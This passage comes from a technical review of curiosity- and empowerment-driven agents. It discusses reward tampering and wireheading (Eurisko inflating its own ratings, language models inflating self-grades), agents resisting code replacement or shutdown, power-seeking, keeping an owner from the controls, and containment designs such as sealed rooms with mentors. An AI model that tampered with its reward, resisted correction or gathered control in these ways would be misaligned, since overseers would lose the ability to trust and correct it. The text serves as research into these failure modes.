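Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows the true environment. They expect the version that has to learn the environment to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it might still use it occasionally.

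A more serious limitation is that an entropy-seeking agent values randomness as if it were information. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument may fail if the box can produce every observation at random with equal probability. Suppose the agent's sensor has 256 possible readings and the box contains a random-number generator. An agent rewarded for prediction error could then collect 8 bits at every step indefinitely. This would be a noisy TV of the agent's own making, which Orseau conceded could count as self-delusion. The information-seeking agent would not have this problem once it understood the generator.

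The claim that the agent already knows what it would introduce into its observations assumes unlimited computing power. An ideal agent can instantly compute what any program will output, but a real one, even without a random-number generator, could write an encryption program whose output it doesn't have time to work out. That output would then look like new information to the agent.

### When the curiosity bonus is a stored number

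The delusion box represents tampering with observations, but an agent might also tamper with the reward function, which is the rule for computing reward, or the reward signal, which is the resulting number. Everitt and Hutter (2018) draw this distinction in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They imagine a program that looks after a computer system and notices that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It finds that it can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing the variable, and then it encrypts the system so that nobody can change the variable back.

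An ideal knowledge-seeker chooses between plans by working out how much it would learn from each, without storing a reward in a variable. A trained network usually gets its curiosity bonus from a separate piece of code, which computes something like prediction error and stores the result as a number. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour came before high numbers. Even if knowledge can't be faked, the stored number can be overwritten. If the agent's actions can reach that number, the protection that Ring and Orseau describe doesn't apply.

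Everitt and Hutter propose a planning method in which the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. Overwriting the stored number later wouldn't improve a simulated future's score, so the agent has no reason to do it. The method leaves the incentive to falsify observations, but a reward for exact information gain wouldn't create that incentive. In theory, an agent that combined this reward with the planning method would be safe from both kinds of tampering. However, the method needs an agent with an explicit model of the world, and Everitt and Hutter know of no way to apply it to agents that learn only which actions tend to bring reward. They also warn against relying too heavily on results about Bayesian agents when the agent is a neural network.

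Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes two incidents in which Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, tampered with its own scores. Eurisko was meant to make interesting discoveries, and it could change its own rules for judging what was interesting. On some nights it rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Another time, a rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It received a very high rating, although it had discovered nothing. Lenat responded by separating the code that computed the ratings from the code that Eurisko could change. Eurisko wasn't a modern learning agent, but it shows that a program can score well for discovery without making discoveries, even if nobody intended this.

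More recently, Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality determined the reward. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model that received outside rewards and gave no grades reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

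Removing the link between grade and reward narrowed the gap between grade and accuracy but didn't always close it. On summaries, the gap fell from about 0.92 to about 0.55. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear, it disappeared or became negative. Models that tampered with their grades sometimes still did the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

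The grade was part of the model's normal output, so neither model had to discover a way to reach its reward, and the reward had nothing to do with curiosity. The experiment is still relevant because the training method works the same way whatever the reward is supposed to measure. A curious agent playing a video game normally can't access the memory that holds its bonus, but the risk is greater for an agent that works on the same computer as its own training code.

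Agents with a stored memory could also earn the same reward twice. For example, an agent that erased its record of the first look into the sealed box could expect another 0.47 bits from looking again. It would have a reason to do this if the designer rewarded what it learns at each step, but not if the designer rewarded how much more it will know at the end than it knows now. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had also studied agents whose environment could rewrite their memories, and that such agents would generally have trouble noticing the changes.

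### Hibbard's alternative: utility over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted a remedy that would also work for agents with other goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he calls the utility functions of knowledge-seeking agents "very specialized". He proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. The agent learns this model, which contains variables that stand for things in the world, from its history. Utility depends on the probable values of those variables, so changing a sensor reading doesn't by itself increase utility.

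In Hibbard's example, a hidden variable is either true or false and is reset at random every four steps. The agent observes it through a sensor that it can also overwrite, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable's next value. With the sensor intact, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average reward of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it can only guess at random and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the designer had instead rewarded a match between the guess and the sensor reading, the agent could have written its guess into the sensor and earned 1 every time.

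Hibbard proves for a related example that the agent never overwrites its sensor, because it needs accurate observations to keep track of the things it cares about. In a deterministic world, an agent with a correct model wouldn't have this reason, since it could predict everything without looking. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so an agent will always need to observe it.

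The remedy also requires a good model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. A harder problem is how to write the utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, agree that Hibbard's agent has no incentive to wirehead, but they note that a designer must specify its utility by hand, in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the designer may not know which part represents what matters.

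Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns its utility function from rewards but is forbidden to take certain actions. For each state an action might lead to, the agent forecasts both the reward its sensor would report and the reward it should receive, given its current beliefs about the true utility function. It may take the action only if the two forecasts agree. If an action would rig the sensor to report 1 everywhere, the first forecast would be near 1 and the second usually lower, so the rule would exclude the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, an agent making a single decision tries to improve the state of the world rather than the sensor reading. They leave open how to specify starting beliefs that make the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor reports the true reward.

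Yampolskiy doubts that any agent could reliably protect its own goals by predicting the effects of changes to itself. An agent that judged 99 per cent of such changes correctly would misjudge one in a hundred, and a fast machine might consider many of them. His calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to err when the stakes are high as when they are low, but it is a reasonable objection to treating a proof about perfect planners as a guarantee.

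Information gain already has the form Hibbard recommends, because it measures the agent's uncertainty about the world. Empowerment in its original form does not, because it is computed over sensor readings.

### Empowerment and the delusion box

Ring and Orseau didn't consider a control-seeking agent, and no published work appears to have analyzed an empowerment-seeking agent with a delusion box, so the argument here is an inference from the definitions. The nearest published result is in a working draft by Csaky (2026). *Prediction and Empowerment* proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden facts of its environment. Csaky's examples use a "settable distractor", something the agent can set as it likes but which has no bearing on anything else.

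Suppose again that the agent's sensor has 256 possible readings. Its empowerment over those readings can't exceed log₂ 256, or 8 bits, because a single reading can't carry more information than that. In a room where its actions can produce 16 different readings, the agent has 4 bits of empowerment. If it also has a delusion box, it can choose any of the 256 readings directly, so it has the full 8 bits wherever the box works.

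Kiefer describes how an agent can use empowerment to choose actions, by moving towards the situations where the capacity is highest. Empowerment is already at its maximum in every situation with a working box, so an agent with one has no reason to enter a larger room or learn a new skill. It has a reason to keep the box, since losing it in the first room would lower its empowerment by 4 bits at every later step. It would care about the rest of the world only as far as the world could affect the box or the sensor.

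Unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, this agent doesn't need to use the box. As *Empowerment* (2013) stresses, only potential influence counts. The agent could leave the box set to a program that changes nothing, and all its beliefs could be true, but it would still get the highest possible reward for being able to control its own display.

An agent that maximises effective empowerment, the influence it actually exercises, would have to use the box. To get 8 bits, it would have to choose each of the 256 readings equally often. Each reading would then depend entirely on the agent's choice and carry no information about the world. Csaky proves more generally that when influence and evidence pass through the same channel, which carries at most b bits, the agent's influence on its observations and the observations' influence on its actions can't add up to more than b bits.

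Defining empowerment over world states changes the result. In the formula, the later state of the inner environment replaces the later sensor reading. The box's program has no effect on that state, so the box adds no empowerment. Csaky shows that when actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, which makes the versions easy to compare. The table assumes that every state of the room produces a different sensor reading.

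| Situation (all figures in bits) | Over sensor readings | Over room states | Over room states and the box's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room, 16 reachable states, no box | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Large room, 64 reachable states, no box | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Small room with box | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Large room with box | 8 | 6 | 14 |

With empowerment over sensor readings, the box makes the two rooms equally good. With empowerment over room states, the large room is better by 2 bits with or without the box. The last column gives the results if the designer counts the pattern stored in the box as part of the world. The agent can set this pattern independently of the room, so the box adds 8 bits to either room's empowerment, and the sensor no longer limits the total. Similarly, one megabyte of blank memory that the agent could write to freely would add 8 million bits, far more than either room offers. The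 designer therefore has to decide which states count, a problem similar to the specification problem that Everitt and Hutter raise for Hibbard's agents.

Csaky's solution counts control over something only if changing it would help the agent learn about a chosen target or affect its success at a task. In small exact examples, the agent then passes over the distractor it can set. But someone has to choose the target or task, so the reward now depends on what people want the agent to do.

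Empowerment over world states also gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors accurate. Empowerment depends on knowing what actions do, which is why the agent with the four-button console gained it by learning what the buttons did. An agent that blinded itself would lose empowerment, because it would gradually lose track of the room and could no longer predict what its actions would do there. The change therefore removes the incentive to falsify observations, but it also makes the state of the world matter to the agent again. For example, the larger room is worth 2 bits more than the smaller one, even if somebody else is already using the larger room.

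## Theory: survival, resources and power as means to each goal

Most agents would prefer a larger room to a smaller one, because they could do more of what they value there. For the same reason, staying switched on and gathering resources are at least somewhat useful for nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) turned this informal idea into theorems about agents with ordinary task rewards. These theorems give a baseline for judging agents that seek knowledge or control for its own sake.

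### Power as a means to most tasks

Turner and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a number to every state. V*(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

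Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot can only stay switched off, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

To predict behaviour, Turner and colleagues also needed to define what "most" reward functions favour without assuming that some are likelier than others. They take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. For example, suppose a robot will end up in the kitchen, in the hall or switched off, and these outcomes are worth 1, 5 and 9 points in some order. Being switched off is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the robot does better by staying on.

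Their main theorem extends this to larger worlds, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, with the same structure but different states, then at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a moment in *Pac-Man* when a ghost will kill the player if the player turns left. Dying leads to one final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes available. Not turning left is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

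Turner and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents rarely observe everything or act optimally, and designers try to choose good reward functions, so counting shuffled reward functions may tell us little about the ones designers choose. Even an optimal agent doesn't always take the route with more power. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with a probability of two thirds when the rewards are random, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others.

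The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reward for information gain. It covers rewards that depend only on the current state, whereas the reward for looking into a sealed box depends on whether the agent has already looked. A designer could count the agent's beliefs as part of the state, but an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information, so its average reward over an unlimited future is zero whatever it does, even if someone switches it off on the first day. Such an agent has a reason to survive only if it maximizes total or discounted information gain, and only while it has something left to learn.

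### Control as the end itself

Empowerment depends only on the current state, so it is one of the reward functions the theorem covers. But how an empowerment-maximiser ranks shutdown follows from the definition of empowerment, without counting reward functions. If being switched off means that no action has any effect, empowerment is then zero, its lowest possible value. With a reward for empowerment alone, shutdown is therefore never better than an alternative that leaves the agent some control, whereas a designer can write a task reward that makes shutdown the best outcome, as in two of the six orders in the robot example.

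The two measures also differ in how much they increase with additional options. In the table, the agent can reach any of a given number of states in one step and stay there. For power, rewards are again random between 0 and 1.

| States to choose from | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 512 | 0.998 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 |

Going from 512 options to 1,024 adds only about a thousandth of a point per step for an agent with a random task, because it could already get close to the best possible reward. An empowerment-maximiser gains a full bit, the same as it gains from going from one option to two. The figures in the power column depend on rewards having an upper limit, as they do in many real tasks. A cleaning robot that can already clean one building perfectly has little use for a second, but an empowerment-maximiser has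 a reason to want the second building if it adds outcomes within the agent's planning period.

Turner and colleagues prefer their measure to empowerment for other reasons. The designer must choose how many steps ahead empowerment looks, and in one of their examples the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two states have equal empowerment although only one lets the agent choose an early outcome and a later one independently. They suggest that counting whole sequences of states could fix this. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalised empowerment along these lines, which measures how much a sequence of actions influences a later sequence of states.

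Tiomkin and colleagues also show that when an agent's actions are weak compared with the forces around it, its empowerment depends on how sensitive the later state is to small actions. An empowerment-maximiser therefore moves towards positions where a slight push makes a large difference, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Among people, comparable positions might be a control room or a senior post.

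However, such agents usually choose actions greedily. At each step the agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, so it stops at the nearest local maximum. It wouldn't give up some control now to gain much more later. This limits what present designs would do, but the limit comes from their planning rather than the reward, so a better planner with the same reward would make that trade.

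### Does AIXI already seek empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that AIXI, which maximises external reward, also maximises empowerment, so it would seek power partly as an end, not only as a means. If they are right, leaving empowerment out of the reward wouldn't remove control-seeking, because it would be built into ideal planning.

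Hayashi and Takahashi base their argument on Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that predicts its own behaviour, using a weighted mixture of candidate policies called ζ, instead of searching through every possible future as AIXI does. They use a term that measures how far ζ is from the optimal policy, π*. They describe this term as an existing part of Self-AIXI, but they added it themselves, since their own equations give it a weight of zero in the original design. To compute it, the agent would need to know the optimal policy it is trying to find. They are also inconsistent about the term's sign. Its weight is positive in the main definition, which as written favours actions that ζ already overrates, but negative in a passage in the appendix.

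The next step identifies this term with part of variational empowerment, an estimate that researchers use when they can't compute empowerment exactly. A second model, q, looks at an outcome and guesses which action caused it:

estimate = average of log₂ [q(action | outcome) / p(action)]

Suppose the agent presses each of the console's four buttons a quarter of the time. A good model can identify from the picture which button was pressed, so the estimate is log₂(1 / 0.25), or 2 bits, which is correct. A model that ignored the picture would assign each button a probability of 0.25, so the estimate would be zero.

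Hayashi and Takahashi use policies in place of these guesses, with ζ as the model and π* as the correct guess. But a policy gives the probability of an action before the outcome, so it can't be used to infer the action from the outcome. For a single press, the substitution makes the probability after the picture equal to the probability before it. The result is log₂(0.25 / 0.25), or zero, even though the console offers 2 bits.

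The last step fails even if one accepts the substitution. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy is supposed to approach the optimal one, and the term shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum. But the term is only the gap between the estimated and true influence, so closing it makes the estimate accurate without giving the agent more influence. If only one button on the console earned reward, the optimal agent would press it every time. The gap would be zero, and the agent's actions would carry no information. The convergence proof they rely on also concerns expected reward, and two policies can earn the same reward with different actions.

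The argument still supports the narrower point that an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus seeks control even when control brings no extra reward. Hayashi and Takahashi extend their concern to an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity, but this depends on treating curiosity and empowerment as the same drive. The sealed box and the known console show that one can be satisfied without satisfying the other at all.

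### Agents that can lose their code

Ring and Orseau asked a related question about survival in the second half of their 2011 paper. They put the agent's program inside the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. At each step, an outside computer runs whatever program is there. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

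Ring and Orseau then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeking agent has a delusion box and knows how its world works. Its program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The intact agent sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. The survival agent has the same utility function, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect something similar in more realistic cases. Once an agent can give itself as much reward as it likes, the main thing it can still lose is the code that does so. They mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways a goal-seeking agent might find safety.

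The knowledge-seeker also has to keep its code intact, because the simpleton that would replace it would not choose informative actions. But survival alone doesn't guarantee reward, since the delusion box can't supply knowledge about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker protects its code without becoming a pure survival agent, though the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

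As with their other results, they give an argument rather than a proof, and they make it for a simpler agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever its prediction is wrong. That agent has the weakness Hibbard pointed out, so if its box contained a source of random numbers, it too would behave much like a survival agent. The conclusion is more secure for the information-seeking agent, which gets no reward from noise it understands.

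An information-seeking agent values its survival as much as the information it still expects to gain. If it expects to learn 100 more bits, a 1 per cent risk of deletion reduces that by 1 bit on average, so if it had to decide at once, it would take the risk only for an experiment that it expected to yield more than 1 bit. It would have no reason to resist deletion once it had nothing left to learn, but this is little reassurance in practice because the world contains far more than 100 bits of information.

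Ring and Orseau didn't analyse a control-seeker, and its reason to resist having its code replaced depends on how control is defined. Effective empowerment drops to zero as soon as the simpleton takes over, because an agent that always does the same thing exerts no influence through its choices. Empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' original sense measures what a body could do under any controller, so replacing the code doesn't lower it immediately. But the new program might wander into a dead end and lower it later, which gives the original agent a reason to prevent the replacement. Under either definition, the agent has a reason to resist for as long as it has control to lose.

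### Agents that try everything

An agent that protects itself may still run into disaster by exploring. Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved this for a large class of reward-seeking agents in the paper that introduced Mentee. Their theorem covers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, which they call the No Heaven assumption.

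Under these conditions, any event that would show up in the agent's history either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The paper uses that word because an advanced agent can normally destroy itself, and losing that ability means losing many others. It compares this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can do serious harm with a pen.

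The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to try some course of action, but tries it only ten times and then never again.
2. Some computable environment matches the real one up to that point, but gives maximal reward for ever after the eleventh try.
3. The agent would never make the eleventh try there either, because its experience would be the same. It would then fall short of the best policy for ever, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal.
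4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything. If some course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent, and this falls to zero as the tries continue.

The argument also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction, such as the destruction of a laboratory or the death of a person. An agent of this kind that kept getting opportunities to cause such an event would eventually cause it or lose the opportunities.

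A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that approach the best value only on average over time. Together, the two theorems apply to BayesExp and Inq, the reward-seekers that use information gain to decide when to explore. They don't apply to AIXI, which can stop exploring. Stopping seems sensible in a dangerous world, though Orseau counted it as a flaw in AIXI.

The theorems don't cover a pure knowledge-seeker either, because in the imagined environment the agent is tempted by external reward, which a knowledge-seeker ignores. A knowledge-seeker would still have a reason to try dangerous experiments if it could learn something from them. If it didn't discount the future, it would do the safe experiments first, as in the example of the locked door, and turn to the dangerous ones when it had little else left to learn.

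### Letting people do the exploring

Mentee avoids the problem by asking a mentor to choose its exploratory actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested it in a maze of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The asymptotically optimal agents did worse than Mentee because they explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

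Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use the same idea in a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic AI. It works in episodes, each with a fixed maximum length. In most episodes, the agent tries to maximise its reward for that episode alone. In exploratory episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions, and the agent watches. The chance of an exploratory episode depends on how much the agent expects to learn from it, about both the world and the mentor's habits:

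probability of exploring = min(1, η × information gain)

The designer chooses the constant η. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, its probability of exploring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Information gain determines only when the agent asks the mentor for help. The agent never chooses its own actions for the information they would provide, so it has no incentive to run harmful experiments. The safety of this approach depends on the mentor being careful, and the agent may not learn about things the mentor would never try.

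Another part of the design removes the agent's incentive to seek power in the outside world. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's messages and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, the agent has already received all the reward it is maximizing.

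Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and that somebody outside could change that number later. They respond by giving less initial weight to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate model in which outsiders can change the reward needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. They have only informal arguments about what the agent would do before then. No computer could run the full design, and the operator rewards convincing answers, which may not be correct.

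### A machine that opens once

A pure information-seeking agent has no mentor and is not confined to a sealed room. It avoids only the traps that would end its own learning, and its most informative option may be a harmful act.

Suppose a machine has four buttons, each with a known output, and a sealed casing. Inside is one of eight equally likely mechanisms. Opening the casing destroys the machine but shows which mechanism it is, which gives 3 bits of information. An intact machine gives 2 bits of empowerment at every step, counting only its four outputs. The table compares three choices over ten steps and counts the empowerment that remains after each step.

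| Choice | Information gained (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open at step 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open at step 10 | 3 | 18 |
| Never open | 0 | 20 |

A knowledge-seeker that values early information more than late opens the machine at once, after which the machine has no further value to it. The figures would be the same if the machine were keeping a patient alive, as long as the patient's death didn't affect what the agent could learn elsewhere. A knowledge-seeker that doesn't discount the future is indifferent between opening the machine at step 1 and at step 10, so even a tiny extra reward for keeping the machine working would make it wait.

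The control-seeker never opens the machine. Turner and colleagues similarly observe that agents with ordinary tasks tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so removes options. The control-seeker still has reason to keep the ability to open the machine, since having it adds a fifth outcome and raises its empowerment to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

Suppose the owner returns, takes over the buttons half of the time and presses them at random. The control-seeker's empowerment over the four outputs drops from 2 bits to 1 if it can see who pressed each button, and to 0.45 if it can't. If the owner plans to open the machine, the control-seeker could lose all of its empowerment. It therefore has a reason at every step to keep the owner away. It preserves the machine but may never give it back, whereas the knowledge-seeker does its damage once.

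### How each goal serves the other

The contrast is weaker if the machine is useful for studying something else. Suppose its outputs could help the agent learn 5 bits about other objects. The knowledge-seeker then does best to use the machine first and open it last, for a total of 8 bits instead of 3. Until it has finished using the machine, the knowledge-seeker has a reason to keep it intact and to stop the owner from interfering. An observer who saw only this period couldn't tell the knowledge-seeker from the control-seeker.

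Control therefore helps a knowledge-seeker as long as it could use that control to learn something new. A telescope, a laboratory, or the money to buy them would have the same value to it as the machine. In a world with a lot to learn, a pure knowledge-seeker might keep wanting more instruments for a very long time.

Knowledge helps a control-seeker too. On the console, the agent had no empowerment until it learned what a button did. Turner and colleagues make the same point about power in an appendix. They describe a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets an average reward of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states, its usable power is 3/4, and knowing how to reach all five raises it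 to 5/6.

*Information is Power* (2021), by Rhinehart and colleagues, combines knowledge-seeking and control-seeking in a single objective. Their agent keeps an estimate of the state of its surroundings, including parts it can't currently see, and aims to keep the entropy of that estimate low. It can do this by finding out where things are and by making them behave more predictably. It usually looks first, because it is hard to control an object without knowing where it is.

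This objective differs from empowerment because it favours one predictable outcome over a wide choice of outcomes. On the four-button console, an agent could satisfy this objective by pressing the same button forever. It also differs from a reward for information gain, which stops once the agent understands a random process. Under this objective, the agent's uncertainty keeps returning as long as something moves unpredictably, so the agent has to keep watching it or make it stop. A person walking around the room, for example, would give the agent a reason to watch them or stop them from moving.

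## Experiments: curious agents and unlearnable noise

An ideal information-seeking agent stops watching static once it recognises that the static is random. Neural-network agents can only estimate information gain, and many designers have instead used a simpler reward, prediction error. Experiments since 2018 show how noise holds these agents' attention and how much various fixes help.

### How a network earns a prediction-error bonus

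Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, mostly without any task reward. Each step works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the picture on the screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features.
2. A prediction network takes these features and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next picture.
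3. The environment produces the next picture, and the encoder turns it into features too.
4. The agent receives a bonus equal to the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

Training adjusts the prediction network to reduce this error and the agent's policy to increase it, so the agent keeps moving on to places the network predicts badly.

The curious agent collected more points than a randomly acting one in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the encoder, although it never received the points as reward. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks creates new and more complicated patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers tend to make games in which seeking novelty leads to progress.

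The choice of encoder also affects which noise the agent notices. One encoder is trained to predict which action led from one image to the next, so its features should describe only what the agent can affect. In principle, these features would leave out a flickering screen that has nothing to do with the agent.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no problems from randomness in their games, so they built an environment meant to cause them. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start. The agent never found that room without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to get there every time.

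They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent could now produce an unpredictable picture at any time. An encoder that keeps only what the agent affects doesn't filter out the television, because the agent does affect it.

The television drastically slowed learning with both encoders tested, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. Bhaskara's *Curiosity-Critic*, a blog post about a later fix, overstates this result when it describes the study as showing that a curious agent will watch the television forever. The agents in the maze also had a task reward to draw them away from the screen.

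Schmidhuber predicted in 1991 that randomness would trap a curious agent. Burda and colleagues add that this can happen without true randomness. A poor learning algorithm, a network that is too small or a hidden part of the environment can have the same effect, so anything too complicated for the agent to learn can act as a noisy television.

### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, an overlapping team gave the network a different prediction problem. In the method of Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a target network with random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its weights never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers:

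bonus = ‖predictor(picture) − target(picture)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but the same picture always produces the same numbers, so the predictor's errors can't come from chance. The predictor does well on pictures similar to those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus measures novelty rather than how well the agent understands what its actions do.

The team tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using an emulator that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. All the agents in this comparison also received the game's points as reward. The agent with the new bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An agent without any curiosity bonus averaged 2,497, and one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next picture's features averaged 400.

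The ordinary prediction-error bonus was therefore worse than no bonus. The agent had learned to move back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't know whether the emulator would repeat its last step and carry it into the next room, so its predictions kept failing, as they would in front of a noisy television.

### Disagreement and estimated noise

Another fix trains several prediction networks and gives the agent a bonus for visiting places where their predictions differ. Suppose an action leads to a reading of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Three networks with little data on this action might predict 2, 5 and 9. With enough data, all three predict the average, 5. Each prediction is still off by 5 every time, but the predictions are now the same, so the bonus disappears.

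This takes more computing than a single network. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the networks often settle on the same outputs too early, which could end the bonus while the agent still has something to learn.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use one network with two outputs. One output predicts the next picture, and the other predicts how much the actual picture will vary around that prediction. The agent's bonus is what remains after subtracting the expected variation:

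bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

The designer chooses the weight η. To stop the network from calling everything noise, training minimises a sum with two parts, where v is the predicted variance of one pixel:

squared error / v + λ × ln v

Predicting a high variance lowers the first part and raises the second. If the average squared error on some transition is E, the sum is smallest when v = E/λ. For pure noise, the average bonus is then E × (1 − η/λ), which is zero when η and λ are equal. If η is smaller than λ, the agent still earns some bonus for watching noise, and if η is larger, it loses reward.

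### Noise that the agent can turn on

Researchers had usually assumed that random network distillation was robust to noise, and agents rewarded for disagreement between networks had avoided noisy televisions in earlier tests. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both methods with noise that depended on the agent's actions. They first used MiniGrid, a set of small rooms with doors, and measured how many different states each agent visited. One action did nothing except fill about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers.

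The television greatly reduced exploration by the prediction-error agent, and random network distillation also did poorly. Agents that used disagreement between networks or subtracted the estimated noise still explored well.

The next test used the video games *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, with no task reward. An extra action replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. This time, the agents that relied on disagreement got stuck on the television, as did those that used random network distillation or features of what the agent can affect. When random pixels replaced the photographs in *Mario*, the agents that relied on disagreement did considerably worse still. Subtracting the estimated noise was the only method tested that didn't fail badly.

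A fixed target network doesn't help if the agent can keep calling up pictures the predictor has never seen. Even a screen of 100 black-or-white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different pictures, so almost every picture is new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that both random network distillation and disagreement fail when the trap contains many novel states.

Their own method also depends on its settings. The table gives their MiniGrid results with η = 1. The second column comes from the formula v = E/λ. The other two show how many new states one of 16 parallel copies of the agent found in an early version of the code.

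| λ | Noise subtracted, in theory | New states without television | New states with television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ten times its size | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | exactly its size | 85 | 5 |
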